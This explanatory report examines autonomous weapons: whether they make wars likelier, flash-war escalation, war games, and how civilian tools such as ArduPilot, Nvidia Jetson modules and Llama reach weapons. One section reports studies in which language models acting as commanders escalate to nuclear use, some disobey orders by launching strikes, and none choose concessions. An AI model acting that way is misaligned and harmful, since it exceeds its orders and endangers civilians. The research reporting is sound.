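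TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that by November, Palantir was making civilian protection part of its sales pitch. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that armies rarely ask for such features and therefore don't get them. He thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides. Without that check, an army can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. The changes to Maven suggest that the Pentagon learned something from Minab, but until it publishes its findings, outsiders can't judge whether it fixed the right things.

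## War games: would these weapons make war more likely?

The total harm from autonomous weapons depends on how many wars there are as well as what happens in each one. There are two main arguments that the weapons would cause more wars. Governments may be quicker to use force if they can send machines instead of soldiers, and machines that react to each other within seconds may turn an incident into a war before anyone can intervene. No country has yet fought a war mainly with autonomous weapons, so much of the evidence comes from war games, in which people or AI models make decisions in an invented crisis.

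### The political cost of starting a war

Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that a government loses political support at home when its soldiers die, which discourages it from starting wars. If machines do the fighting, this deterrent weakens. An invasion of a much weaker country becomes easier to justify to voters. Small clashes between equally strong countries also become more likely, and any of these could escalate.

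This can happen even if the weapons work properly. Simmons-Edler and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that autonomous weapons comply with basic military ethics and harm no more civilians than soldiers would. The problem gets worse as the weapons improve, because better machines can replace more soldiers.

Russell points out that more accurate attacks can still do more harm if armies launch more of them. The same is true of whole wars. Even if autonomous weapons cut the deaths in an average war by 60%, total deaths would rise if wars became more than 2.5 times as frequent.

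Wars could become that much more frequent because a government deciding whether to attack mostly counts its own dead. If the attacker's soldiers make up a tenth of the deaths in a war and machines replace all of them, the war does the government almost no political damage, but deaths in that war fall by only 10%. Total deaths across all wars then rise if wars become more than about 1.11 times as frequent. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that a country unable to kill the invader's soldiers may try to deter it with terrorism instead, which would add to civilian deaths.

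Some evidence suggests that governments and voters are more willing to send machines than people. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) cites studies in which US presidents, security officials and the American public were more willing to support missions with drones than with crewed aircraft. But supporting a drone mission is very different from supporting a war, and other research it cites suggests that voters care more about a war's aims and chances of success than about casualties. Autonomous weapons can also help deter an attack, as the United States hopes they will for Taiwan.

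Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose that armies use autonomous weapons only alongside soldiers, so that the government always has some of its own people at risk. War would still carry the political risk of casualties, but a government would have to endanger its soldiers partly to restrain itself. They concede that a state might need fully autonomous weapons if it could not stop an aggressor's any other way.

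### Escalation at machine speed

A war could also start without any government choosing it. Kempkey and colleagues cite Horowitz (2019) and Altmann and Sauer (2017) on the concern that machine-speed decisions would remove the time and human judgement that helped calm past crises. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* mentions the fear of "flash wars", a name that recalls the flash crash of 6 May 2010. That day, a large automated sell order set off other trading programs, and American share prices plunged within minutes before mostly recovering. The fall in the main futures contract stopped after the exchange's software halted trading in it for five seconds.

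Something similar could happen between two rival fleets, each guarded by autonomous drones. One drone's navigation fails, and it flies too close to the other fleet. The other fleet's software classifies it as an attacker and shoots it down. The first fleet's software then attacks the drones responsible, which provokes another response. Apart from the faulty drone, every machine follows its instructions, but nobody has tested how the two sets of instructions interact.

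Suppose each response is 20% stronger than the one before. After 30 responses, the fighting is about 237 times as intense as at the start. Those 30 responses take about a week if commanders spend six hours on each, and their leaders can telephone each other on the first day. The same escalation takes a minute if software responds every two seconds.

The clash in this example escalates because each response is stronger than the last, not because of speed alone. If each response were 20% weaker than the last, the clash would die out, and faster machines would end it sooner. But speed leaves people no time to notice that the responses are growing and change the instructions.

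Weapons move more slowly than financial trades, which is somewhat reassuring. A drone flying at 100 km/h needs six minutes to cover ten kilometres. The danger is greatest where opposing forces are already close together, as they often are in the disputed waters around China.

A flash war would also be harder to stop than a flash crash. A stock exchange can halt trading for everyone, and exchanges cancelled thousands of trades after the 2010 crash, but nobody has the authority to halt two armies or the power to undo a missile strike. Each side could program its weapons to stop after the first exchange of fire and wait for a person's orders, but it would fear that the enemy's weapons would keep shooting during the pause. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that an AI race would increase the risk of war by speeding up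 military automation and leaving less time for decisions in a crisis.

### The RAND game

RAND, an American research institute that advises the US military, tested the idea in a war game. Yuna Wong, who led the study, describes the set-up in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). In the scenario, China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all sides had autonomous weapons. Wong's team wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anybody much caring. Wong recalls that it became "a different game" after the conflict escalated and people died.

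RAND concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation in the game. It also judged that machines would probably be worse than people at interpreting the signals rivals send each other, especially signals meant to de-escalate. For example, software trained to find threats may detect a ship without recognising, as a captain may, that it is turning away to ease tensions.

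To show resolve, the players also changed how autonomous their weapons were. This makes some sense, because a threat is more believable if the side making it can no longer back down. But the rival has to know about the change. As with the Altius, an outsider may be unable to tell whether a person still controls a weapon. The state that gives up control then takes on the extra danger without making its threat more believable.

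RAND called the study exploratory, and it rests on a single game. The autonomous forces were imaginary, so people had to decide how those forces would behave. The game is good evidence that escalation of this kind could surprise experienced players, but it doesn't show how often such escalation would happen.

### Losing a drone and losing a crew

Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, ran several games at once that differed in one detail. He randomly divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams. Each team played American planners in a crisis between two invented countries, Katunia and its neighbour Dakastan, which was a US ally. A Katunian missile destroyed an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, and the team had 30 minutes to recommend a response. The aircraft was a Predator drone for four teams and a crewed plane for the other three, who were responding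 to the deaths of all four people on board.

All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, while none of the four that lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference and the same three teams would have recommended strikes anyway, there was a 1 in 35 chance that random assignment would put exactly those three in the crewed games. Lin-Greenberg also supported the result with a survey experiment on military officers.

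The teams that lost a drone still responded. One moved its flights further from the border and asked diplomats to condemn the attack. Another planned to send fighter escorts with future drones and threatened to use force next time. In their discussions, all the teams that lost a crew wanted to weaken Katunia's forces, and two spoke of punishing it, but none of the drone teams expressed either aim.

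The crewed plane also cost more, at $17 million against about $4 million for the drone, so the games don't fully separate the effect of deaths from the effect of cost. A real case suggests that cost matters less. On 20 June 2019, during high tension over the Iran nuclear deal, Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk drone worth $130 million. President Trump said the next day that he had called off retaliatory strikes ten minutes beforehand because they would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. The United States carried out a cyberattack instead. Trump had earlier said that a person on board "would have made a big, big difference." The World's *ladder theory part i* (2022) credits the absence of a crew with keeping the incident from starting a wider war. That is plausible, but the strikes came so close to happening that the absence of a crew hardly guaranteed this outcome.

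Two incidents in 2015 fit the same pattern. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October, and Russia publicly ignored it. In November Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. But losing a crew doesn't always lead to an attack. When North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969 and killed 31 people, the United States sent a large force to the region but did not strike.

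Lin-Greenberg argues that governments do not limit drones to missions where little is at stake, since China uses them over disputed waters and the United States has sent them to the Baltic states. He accepts that restraint has limits, because repeated losses could leave a country with so few drones that it could not spare any more.

A rival may also take a drone less seriously, knowing that the side using it has little to lose. Some of Lin-Greenberg's players preferred a crewed bomber to a similar uncrewed one because it showed "skin in the game", he told Military Times in *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more* (2019). RAND likewise found that crewed systems may be better for deterrence. Lin-Greenberg's games do not show whether Chinese or Russian officers would react as his participants did.

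Lin-Greenberg concludes that drones make confrontations more frequent but generally less intense, according to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*. Whether this means more wars depends on the size of both effects. Suppose 100 confrontations with crewed aircraft lead to four wars. If drones triple the number of confrontations but 1% of them lead to war, there are three wars. If 2% do, there are six. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to tell whether drones lead to more wars or fewer.

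The restraint he found also applies when machines are destroyed. An autonomous weapon that kills people, by mistake or by design, gives the other side the same reason for revenge as a pilot who kills them. This fits with the RAND game, where the first human deaths changed the course of the game. Weapons that target people are therefore much more dangerous in a crisis than drones that destroy other drones, which may be fairly safe.

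### Language models as commanders

Researchers have recently begun to replace the human players in war games with language models. These tests are more relevant to decision-support systems than to autonomous weapons, because a language model would more likely advise a general than steer a drone. Claude, for example, already helps analysts in Maven. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but a model could still influence the options those people consider.

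In an early test, Rivera and colleagues (2024) asked five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to lead invented countries, while another model worked out the consequences of their actions. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), all five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, but most models occasionally chose extreme violence or nuclear strikes. Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 newer models and found that some disobeyed orders by launching nuclear strikes, and that better reasoning did not prevent this. These results are now mostly of historical interest because developers have since replaced the models.

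In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an action and then chose one, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one, and the opponent could not tell that this had happened.

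The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each level.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signals, such as raising the alert level | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from simulated accidents, although the moves it intended were already extreme. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent reduced its level of violence only a quarter of the time.

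GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne warns that a model that looks cautious in one test may be dangerous under time pressure, which is a good reason to test models with and without deadlines. However, the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Payne also gave the leaders personalities, so some of what looks like a model's character may come from the role it was assigned. For example, Gemini wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was "a tool, not just a trait", but the briefing had described one of the two leaders as unpredictable.

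League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, found much less escalation at first. They had AI players lead two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute, choose their own goals and describe their own moves. The two sides avoided war, even when one side had new tactical nuclear weapons. League and Dawson then told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons. The study included only a few runs of each version and can't show whether the goal or some other feature of the design explains the difference from Payne's results. But an army using such a model would give it goals, so the version with an assigned goal may be the most realistic.

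*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test, put 151 scenarios to eight American and Chinese models. It varied the wording and the country the model was advising, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about a crisis, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended threatening nuclear force 8% to 22% of the time, depending on the model.

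The answers were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked such a model once wouldn't know that asking again might produce very different advice. But consistency wouldn't make the advice good. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in these scenarios and recommended nuclear use most often.

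The models recommended a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. The difference may reflect the countries' different nuclear doctrines, which some of the models' explanations mentioned, rather than bias.

GPT-5.2 took part in both this test and Payne's, so a difference between models can't explain why it used nuclear weapons in 64% of Payne's games but in under 2% of these answers. Repetition explains some of the gap. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a player with a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would do so in about 28% of games. The rest probably comes from the design of Payne's games, in which models faced an opponent who hit back and every game ended with a winner.

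### Why simulated choices may not predict real ones

People in a war game know that nobody will die. Lin-Greenberg notes that low stakes and compressed timetables may make players take more risks than they would in a real crisis, and League and Dawson think that games push players to act. A real president may do very little for days, but a game played that way would be dull. Lin-Greenberg's players were military planners, who may worry less about public opinion than elected leaders do.

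Models may also repeat history. League and Dawson describe Napoleonic war games in which the model playing France apparently did this, invading Russia in 1812 whatever had happened before. Such a model may be least reliable in a new kind of crisis, when a government would most want advice. Running it a thousand times doesn't help, because each run has the same bias.

The answer options given to a model also affect its choices. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, two models refused to cooperate with arms control about 70% of the time. When the researchers repeated some of these questions with "None of the above" as an option, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and each time they proposed cooperating under certain conditions. The earlier refusals were partly due to the lack of a suitable option.

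The benchmark has no human answers to compare with the models' answers. Rivals would also see a model's advice only through the government's actions, and none of these tests measured whether officials would follow that advice. We can therefore infer little from the rates about the chance of a real nuclear war. Comparisons within one experiment are more trustworthy, because a bias that affects every version of a game cannot by itself explain a difference between them. Lin-Greenberg's finding that teams were more likely to recommend strikes when a crew had died therefore deserves more weight than the exact share of teams that did so.

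### From a small war to a great-power war

Kempkey and colleagues break the path from a small war to one between great powers into four steps. They write the risk as a product:

risk = *C* × *I* × *E* × (1 − *D*)

*C* is the rate of smaller conflicts, *I* is the chance that great powers become involved on opposing sides, *E* is the chance that this creates serious pressure to escalate, and *D* is the chance that someone calms the situation. If *C* is measured in conflicts per year, the result is the expected number of great-power wars per year.

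The paper doesn't put numbers into the formula, but an invented example shows how it works. In 2024 there were 61 active conflicts involving at least one state, the most since records began in 1946. Suppose that rival great powers become involved in 10% of them each year, that 5% of those cases create serious pressure to escalate, and that people defuse 95% of those crises. The risk is 61 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about 1.5% a year. If people defuse only 90%, the risk doubles to about 3%, because twice as many crises escalate. Losing even a little time for diplomacy could therefore raise the risk a great deal.

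The history of the Cold War seems to be evidence against this. The superpowers backed opposing sides in dozens of wars, and none led to a direct war between them. Kempkey and colleagues think this was because *D* was high, although sometimes only just high enough. Between 1977 and 1984, American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms, nearly three a week, and people had to assess each one before ruling it out. If an automated system had handled them, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly responding to each, there would have been a 68% chance of at least one mistaken response.

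A less alarming explanation is that these wars were never very likely to spread. The record isn't enough to show whether this is right, because if there were 40 such wars and each had a 7% chance of becoming a superpower war, there would still be about a 5% chance that none would.

Kempkey and colleagues think AI is "somewhat likely" to raise the risk by this route, because cheap autonomous weapons make it easier for great powers to take part in other countries' wars, faster decisions add to the pressure, and AI-generated disinformation makes it harder to de-escalate. They are more confident that the risk will rise than about the size of the increase, which they say may be small. Their probability terms come from a British intelligence scale for how likely an event is, so "somewhat likely" describes the chance that the risk will rise, not how much it will rise.

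Some of the effects also work against each other. Great powers often use proxies, local forces that fight on their behalf, because this lets them deny involvement and avoid a direct clash. AI could make involvement both more common and easier to deny, so *I* might rise while *E* falls. Better early-warning tools could raise *D*. All of this depends on advanced AI reaching smaller states and armed groups, and the authors don't try to predict when it will.

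Even the direction of the effect on *E* is less certain than they suggest. They expect autonomous weapons to increase the pressure to escalate, partly because the weapons might attack a great power's forces by mistake. Lin-Greenberg's games and the 2019 shootdown suggest that the pressure would be much lower if those forces were uncrewed. The effect on *E* therefore depends partly on how quickly the great powers switch to uncrewed ships and aircraft, and on whether the weapons they face can distinguish these from crewed ones.

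## How civilian AI research ends up in weapons

A weapon needs object recognition to tell a crewed ship from an uncrewed one, and civilian researchers have published many thousands of papers on that problem. Military engineers can build on this work, and often on finished code and chips as well, which makes autonomous weapons cheaper to build. It also makes an arms race harder to prevent, because most of the people who produce the research, code and chips are not trying to build weapons.

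### The same problems in a warehouse and on a battlefield

Warehouse robots and armed drones both have to detect objects, track them, find their way without GPS and share work with other robots.

An object detector takes an image and returns boxes around the objects it finds, each with a label and a confidence score. A warehouse's detector might be trained to recognise parcels, pallets and people. To make it find tanks, engineers keep the network and most of what it has learned about edges and shapes, and continue its training on labelled pictures of tanks. This fine-tuning takes far less data and computing than starting from nothing. Tracking software then follows a box from one frame to the next, whether it contains a pedestrian in front of a self-driving car or a truck filmed from a drone.

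Satellite navigation signals are weak indoors, and jammers drown them out at the front line. In both places a robot can measure its movement with a downward-facing camera. If the camera is at height *h* and has a focal length of *f* pixels, a mark on the ground that shifts by *p* pixels between two pictures means the robot has moved *hp*/*f*. With *f* = 1,000, a shift of 50 pixels means 5 centimetres at a height of one metre and 5 metres at a height of 100 metres. The errors add up, so a 1% error in a drone's estimate puts it 100 metres out after ten kilometres. The drone can correct this by comparing the camera's pictures with stored pictures of the terrain, much as a warehouse robot checks its position against markers on the floor.

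Mathematicians call dividing work among robots an assignment problem. Suppose robot A is 2 minutes from shelf 1 and 3 minutes from shelf 2, while robot B is 3 minutes from shelf 1 and 9 minutes from shelf 2. If A goes to shelf 1, which is nearest to it, and B goes to shelf 2, they travel for 11 minutes in total, compared with 6 if they swap. The same calculation can assign drones to the trucks they will attack.

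A battlefield is harder for a robot than a warehouse in one respect, because enemy soldiers hide and jam radios. But armies tolerate more failure. A commander would accept Russell's weapon that works 80% of the time, while no warehouse would keep a robot that drops one parcel in five. Simmons-Edler and colleagues judged in 2024 that methods from self-driving cars and computer vision were already enough for a tracked robot to drive around, detect soldiers and shoot at them with useful accuracy. Combining the parts takes real work, but many engineers can do it.

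### ArduPilot and the attack on Russia's bombers

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked Russian air bases with small drones hidden in lorries. One of the bases was more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Ukrinform's *Source* reported that the SBU designed the drones itself and that Russia lost 41 aircraft. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) compared videos with satellite images and counted 12 aircraft destroyed, two damaged and eight possibly damaged.

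The drones flew with ArduPilot, a free autopilot that began as a hobby project in 2007. The pilots steered them over Russia's mobile phone networks, which delay the video and the commands. A quadcopter tips over unless something adjusts its motors many times a second, and a pilot who sees the video late can't do that. ArduPilot makes these adjustments on board, so the pilot only has to indicate where the drone should go. It can also fly the drone to preset points if the link fails. The SBU said some drones lost their signal and carried on "using artificial intelligence along a preplanned route".

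ArduPilot cannot recognize a bomber. According to CSIS's *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, the Ukrainians added a small computer such as a Raspberry Pi, a webcam, a phone modem and explosives, at a total cost of $600 to $1,000 per drone. They probably also trained image-recognition models on old Soviet bombers in Ukrainian museums, so that the software could identify fuel tanks and missile mounts. People mostly flew these drones by remote control, and nobody has publicly confirmed that the software carried out any strike by itself.

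In the code of conduct that ArduPilot (2018) adopted, the developers promised not to "knowingly support or facilitate the weaponization" of systems that use their software. But the code binds only the developers. The software's licence, GPLv3, lets anyone run and change it for any purpose, and an army that changes it for its own use doesn't have to publish the changes. When a user asked about military drones in the project's forum thread *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, a developer replied that the team could do little beyond refusing to support or advertise them. The same developer mentioned that ArduPilot fully supports search and rescue. The capabilities that search and rescue drones need, such as holding a course, can also be used in weapons.

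ArduPilot's founders could have prevented this use only by never publishing the autopilot. Even then, Ukraine could have used PX4, another open-source autopilot. Chris Anderson, one of the founders, did not sound regretful. 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* reports that he wrote under a video of the attack, "That's ArduPilot, launched from my basement 18 years ago. Crazy."

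### A robot's computer in the Lancet

Russia's Lancet loitering munition contains foreign parts, even though hardware should be easier to withhold than code, because every drone needs its own chip. In *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts*, Faragasso reviewed pictures of captured Lancets and reports on their parts. The parts included a Jetson TX2, a small computer that the American company Nvidia sells for robots and other machines that have to run AI without a data centre. It uses about 7.5 watts, less than many light bulbs. The motor was a Czech model popular with model-aircraft hobbyists, and some of the pictures showed tape over the maker's logo. The satellite-navigation unit was Swiss.

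Russian engineers had to program the module to find targets, pass them to an operator and guide the strike. They also added a one-to-three-kilogram warhead and a rangefinder that detonates the warhead just short of the target, which defeats the cages crews weld onto their vehicles. As with other wrecks, the hardware alone doesn't show how autonomously the drone operated.

Software from another Russian drone is much better evidence. According to Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026), which draws partly on the New York Times, Russia tested Molniya drones with newer Jetson Orin modules in Zaporizhzhia between May and July 2026. On 6 July, one of them hit a petrol station and killed three people. The module that Ukrainian specialists examined was unencrypted and contained pictures of the terrain and software trained to recognise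 petrol-station equipment, among other things. The specialists concluded that an operator had designated the area or target and that the drone had then selected an object by itself, probably the propane tanks.

If they are right, this drone was an autonomous weapon, although one could argue that the operator had already selected the petrol station and left only the aim point to the software. The evidence comes from one side of the war, but it includes the program itself, which the UN experts in Libya never had. According to *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles* (Jackson, 2026), the fact-checking site Snopes found no credible evidence that the reports were false but withheld a verdict because Russia had not confirmed them.

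Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in 2022, but a Jetson Orin that Ukraine found in a new Russian cruise missile in 2026 had markings from October 2025, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile*. Jackson cites a Reuters report on customs records showing that about $17.6 million of Nvidia goods, including some Jetson TX2 systems, entered Russia through Hong Kong firms in the last five months of 2023. A tenth of that money would have bought about 3,500 modules at $500 each. OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile* reports that Nvidia says it can't track its products after selling them.

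Faragasso wants manufacturers to sell critical parts directly, without distributors, and to stop exporting some of them to China. This would probably make the modules more expensive and slower to obtain. It would not cut Russia off, since a module is about the size of a credit card and a smuggler could carry hundreds in a suitcase. Much of the burden would also fall on honest customers. More than three million developers have built on Nvidia's robotics products, according to NVIDIA (2026).

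Shilov (2026) notes in *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims* that, outside Russia, American export controls focus on AI accelerators, the powerful processors in data centres, and don't cover hardware that runs models locally. Simmons-Edler and colleagues calculated that the legal threshold was 48 times the speed of a Jetson Orin NX. This overstates the gap, because the threshold of 4,800 multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. For 8-bit operations, which Nvidia uses to rate the module, the threshold is 600 trillion a second, or six times the module's 100 trillion. Their conclusion still holds. A government that lowered the threshold far enough to cover the Jetson would also have to license the computers in delivery robots and farm drones.

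### Llama and ChatBIT

Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted Llama, a language model that the American company Meta lets people download. They fine-tuned an early version with 13 billion parameters on about 100,000 records of military dialogue to answer questions and process intelligence, and called the result ChatBIT.

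Training even the first 13-billion-parameter Llama took Meta about 135,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's A100 chips, or 15 years on a single chip. The United States restricted exports of the A100 to China in 2022, but the researchers could simply download the trained model. Export controls on chips are much less useful if companies give away the models trained on them.

ChatBIT could become a decision-support system, but it is not a weapon. There is no public evidence that Chinese commanders have relied on it. Its developers reported that it outperformed some rival models, but Reuters noted that they didn't explain how they measured this.

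Meta could more easily have prevented the Chinese army from using Llama than ArduPilot's developers or Nvidia could have prevented military use of their products, because it could have kept the model on its own servers and chosen its customers. Instead, it relied on a licence that forbade military use. Meta correctly called the Chinese army's use unauthorised, but the licence did not prevent it. Withdrawing Llama now would achieve little, because Chinese companies publish their own open models, such as Alibaba's Qwen.

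### Redmon's decision

Joseph Redmon, then at the University of Washington, was the lead author of the 2015 paper that introduced YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), an object detector. Many earlier detectors proposed hundreds or thousands of regions in a picture and classified each one. YOLO divides the picture into a grid and predicts all the boxes around objects and their labels in a single pass, which made it fast enough for live video. A shop can use that speed to count customers, and a drone can use it to detect a truck before flying over it.

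In February 2020, Redmon announced on Twitter that he had stopped doing computer vision research. He wrote that he had loved the work, but the military applications and privacy concerns "eventually became impossible to ignore". About two months later, other developers released YOLOv4, which was faster and more accurate than Redmon's last version.

His concern about privacy has since received some statistical support. *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology* (Kalluri et al., Nature, 2025) analysed papers from a leading computer vision conference and the patents that cite them. The number of papers linked to patents that enable surveillance rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. Part of that increase must come from the field publishing far more papers by the end of the period, and a citation doesn't show that the invention depended on the paper. Nobody seems to have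 produced a comparable figure for weapons, whose designers rarely publish patents that explain how the weapons find their targets.

### When governments take an interest in research

Military demand can also change civilian research. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argued in 2024 that when autonomous weapons become central to national defence, governments will treat machine learning as they once treated nuclear physics, restricting what researchers publish and where they travel. In 2025 they added that uncertainty makes such restrictions more likely, because officials who can't tell which results matter to national security may restrict too many as a precaution.

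They think such restrictions would fail, because the code and expertise have already spread around the world. The restrictions could even backfire. Their example is the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen, who went on to lead China's rocket programme after the United States expelled him in the 1950s.

Governments also want researchers to work for them. By 2021, an estimated 48 Chinese universities and 45 companies were working on uncrewed underwater vehicle projects. In the United States, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has proposed placing military AI centres inside universities. Simmons-Edler and colleagues worry that students may end up doing classified work they never chose, in departments where security officials influence publishing and hiring.

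Simmons-Edler and colleagues also raise a legal danger that few computer scientists have probably considered. Under the laws of war, a civilian building can become a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. A university data centre that runs targeting software might qualify. They fear that individual researchers might also become lawful targets, but this seems less likely, because civilians keep their protection unless they take a direct part in hostilities, and writing a general-purpose vision model falls well short of that.

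So far, their forecast has been more accurate about chips and people than about publication. The United States controls exports of advanced chips, and since 2020 it has barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to military-civil fusion. Applicants for American federal research grants must disclose their foreign positions and funding. But American export rules exempt openly published research, so a university group can put a new tracking algorithm online without a licence. Leading AI companies publish less than they used to, partly for commercial reasons. OpenAI cited competition as well as safety when it withheld the design of GPT-4 in 2023.

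Simmons-Edler and colleagues are right that the chip controls do almost nothing about drones, but their criticism is a little unfair because drones were never the controls' main purpose. Large models that advise commanders need a great deal of computing to train, so the controls can at least delay their development, provided that nobody publishes an equivalent model.

### What researchers could do

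Simmons-Edler and colleagues want universities to supervise military money as they already supervise industry money, with disclosure and ethics training, rather than refuse all of it. They also want students to be able to opt in to classified work, and they suggest review boards similar to those for biosafety. Such a board would notice a project to identify soldiers in drone footage, but it would have had little reason to stop YOLO or ArduPilot, whose developers had no military purpose to declare.

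A licence that forbids military use reaches further, because it applies to everyone who downloads the work, but it is hard to enforce. It may deter a company that fears a lawsuit, but Meta has little prospect of suing the Chinese army. Such a licence also fails the standard definition of open source, which prohibits restrictions on fields of use, so projects like ArduPilot would have to give up their open-source status, which their contributors value. Hardware sellers have somewhat more control. Holybro's *Code of Conduct*, for example, rules out sales of its drone parts for weapons, although the company still has to find out what its customers intend.

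Simmons-Edler and colleagues would rather restrict military datasets and trained weapons models than basic research. They expect the quality of training data to limit autonomous weapons more than access to algorithms will. The three cases partly support them. ArduPilot, the Jetson and Llama were all general-purpose, and pictures of bombers, pictures of petrol stations and records of military conversations helped make them useful for war. But the pictures were easy to get, since anyone can photograph a petrol station and Ukraine had the bombers in its museums. Restrictions would matter more for data that is hard to collect, such as the combat footage Ukraine uses to train its Avengers models. An ally that receives such footage, or a company that trains on it, could agree not to pass it on.

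Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, propose in their 2026 paper that AI researchers help lead arms control. They want researchers to develop ways for countries to check each other's military AI, and to agree on which parts inspectors may see, such as the code, the training data or the logs. Their model is a Cold War treaty that banned only one of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons that the warheads gave off. No equivalent measurement exists for a neural network, and diplomats can't invent one, which is a good reason to involve the people who build the networks.

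One proposal from Fujimoto and Benz is to monitor the computing power used for military AI. They suspect that computing power predicts danger better in military systems than in AI generally, and they call for experiments to test this. The Molniya is a difficult case for the proposal because its software ran on a cheap module, which inspectors watching data centres might well have missed. Monitoring could work better for the large models behind command software. Fujimoto and Benz also admit that governments may refuse to reveal weaknesses to their rivals. They suggest starting with regular meetings between experts, like the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons.

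### Openness, defenders and rediscovery

Openness also helps countries defend themselves. With ArduPilot, Ukraine didn't have to write its own autopilot during an invasion. This probably matters most to the poorer side in a war, since a richer one can pay to develop its own. But Russia benefits too. Its Klin attack drone combines a Jetson with the Cube Orange, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI-enabled “Klin” drone runs on US-made Nvidia modules*. The Cube Orange is a commercial flight controller on which hobbyists commonly run ArduPilot.

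A more general objection to restraint is that someone else will soon rediscover whatever a researcher withholds. YOLOv4 and Qwen show that stopping after publication achieves little. YOLOv4 built on Redmon's published code, and Alibaba's engineers borrowed from Llama's published design for Qwen, releasing a model about the same size as ChatBIT's base only seven months after the first Llama appeared. These cases are much weaker evidence that others would soon rediscover work that was never published. Rediscovery is slowest where it requires expensive computing or data that only an army can collect.

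## Researchers and companies that refuse weapons work

Researchers can't control what others do with their published work, but they can refuse to work on weapons or with institutions that build them, and companies can refuse to sell. The best-known refusals since 2018 range from a boycott that lasted a few days to a lawsuit that is still going on.

### The KAIST boycott

In February 2018 KAIST, one of South Korea's leading universities, opened a centre for military AI with Hanwha Systems, an arms company whose parent group had made cluster munitions. A Korean newspaper reported that the partners were joining a global competition to develop autonomous weapons. In April Toby Walsh and more than 50 other AI researchers, from about 30 countries, announced a boycott. They said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or work with them until its president promised that the centre would not develop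 autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control".

KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, made the promise almost at once, and the researchers ended the boycott within days. The centre stayed open, and its announced projects included decision software for commanders, navigation for large uncrewed submarines, and object recognition and tracking. The researchers had no way to check how Hanwha would use the results. Shin also said KAIST had never intended to build such weapons. If that is true, the boycott did not prevent any from being built, but it got him to commit publicly to a standard that the United States declines to adopt.

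The researchers succeeded quickly because their demand was easy to meet and the institution depends on foreign collaborators. The same threat would have had little effect on Hanwha, which doesn't rely on visiting academics.

### The pledge of July 2018

Three months later, at an AI conference in Stockholm, the Future of Life Institute published a pledge that anyone in the field could sign. Signatories promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use of" lethal autonomous weapons, and called on governments to pass laws against them. About 2,400 individuals and 160 organisations had signed by then, including Google DeepMind, its founder Demis Hassabis, and Elon Musk.

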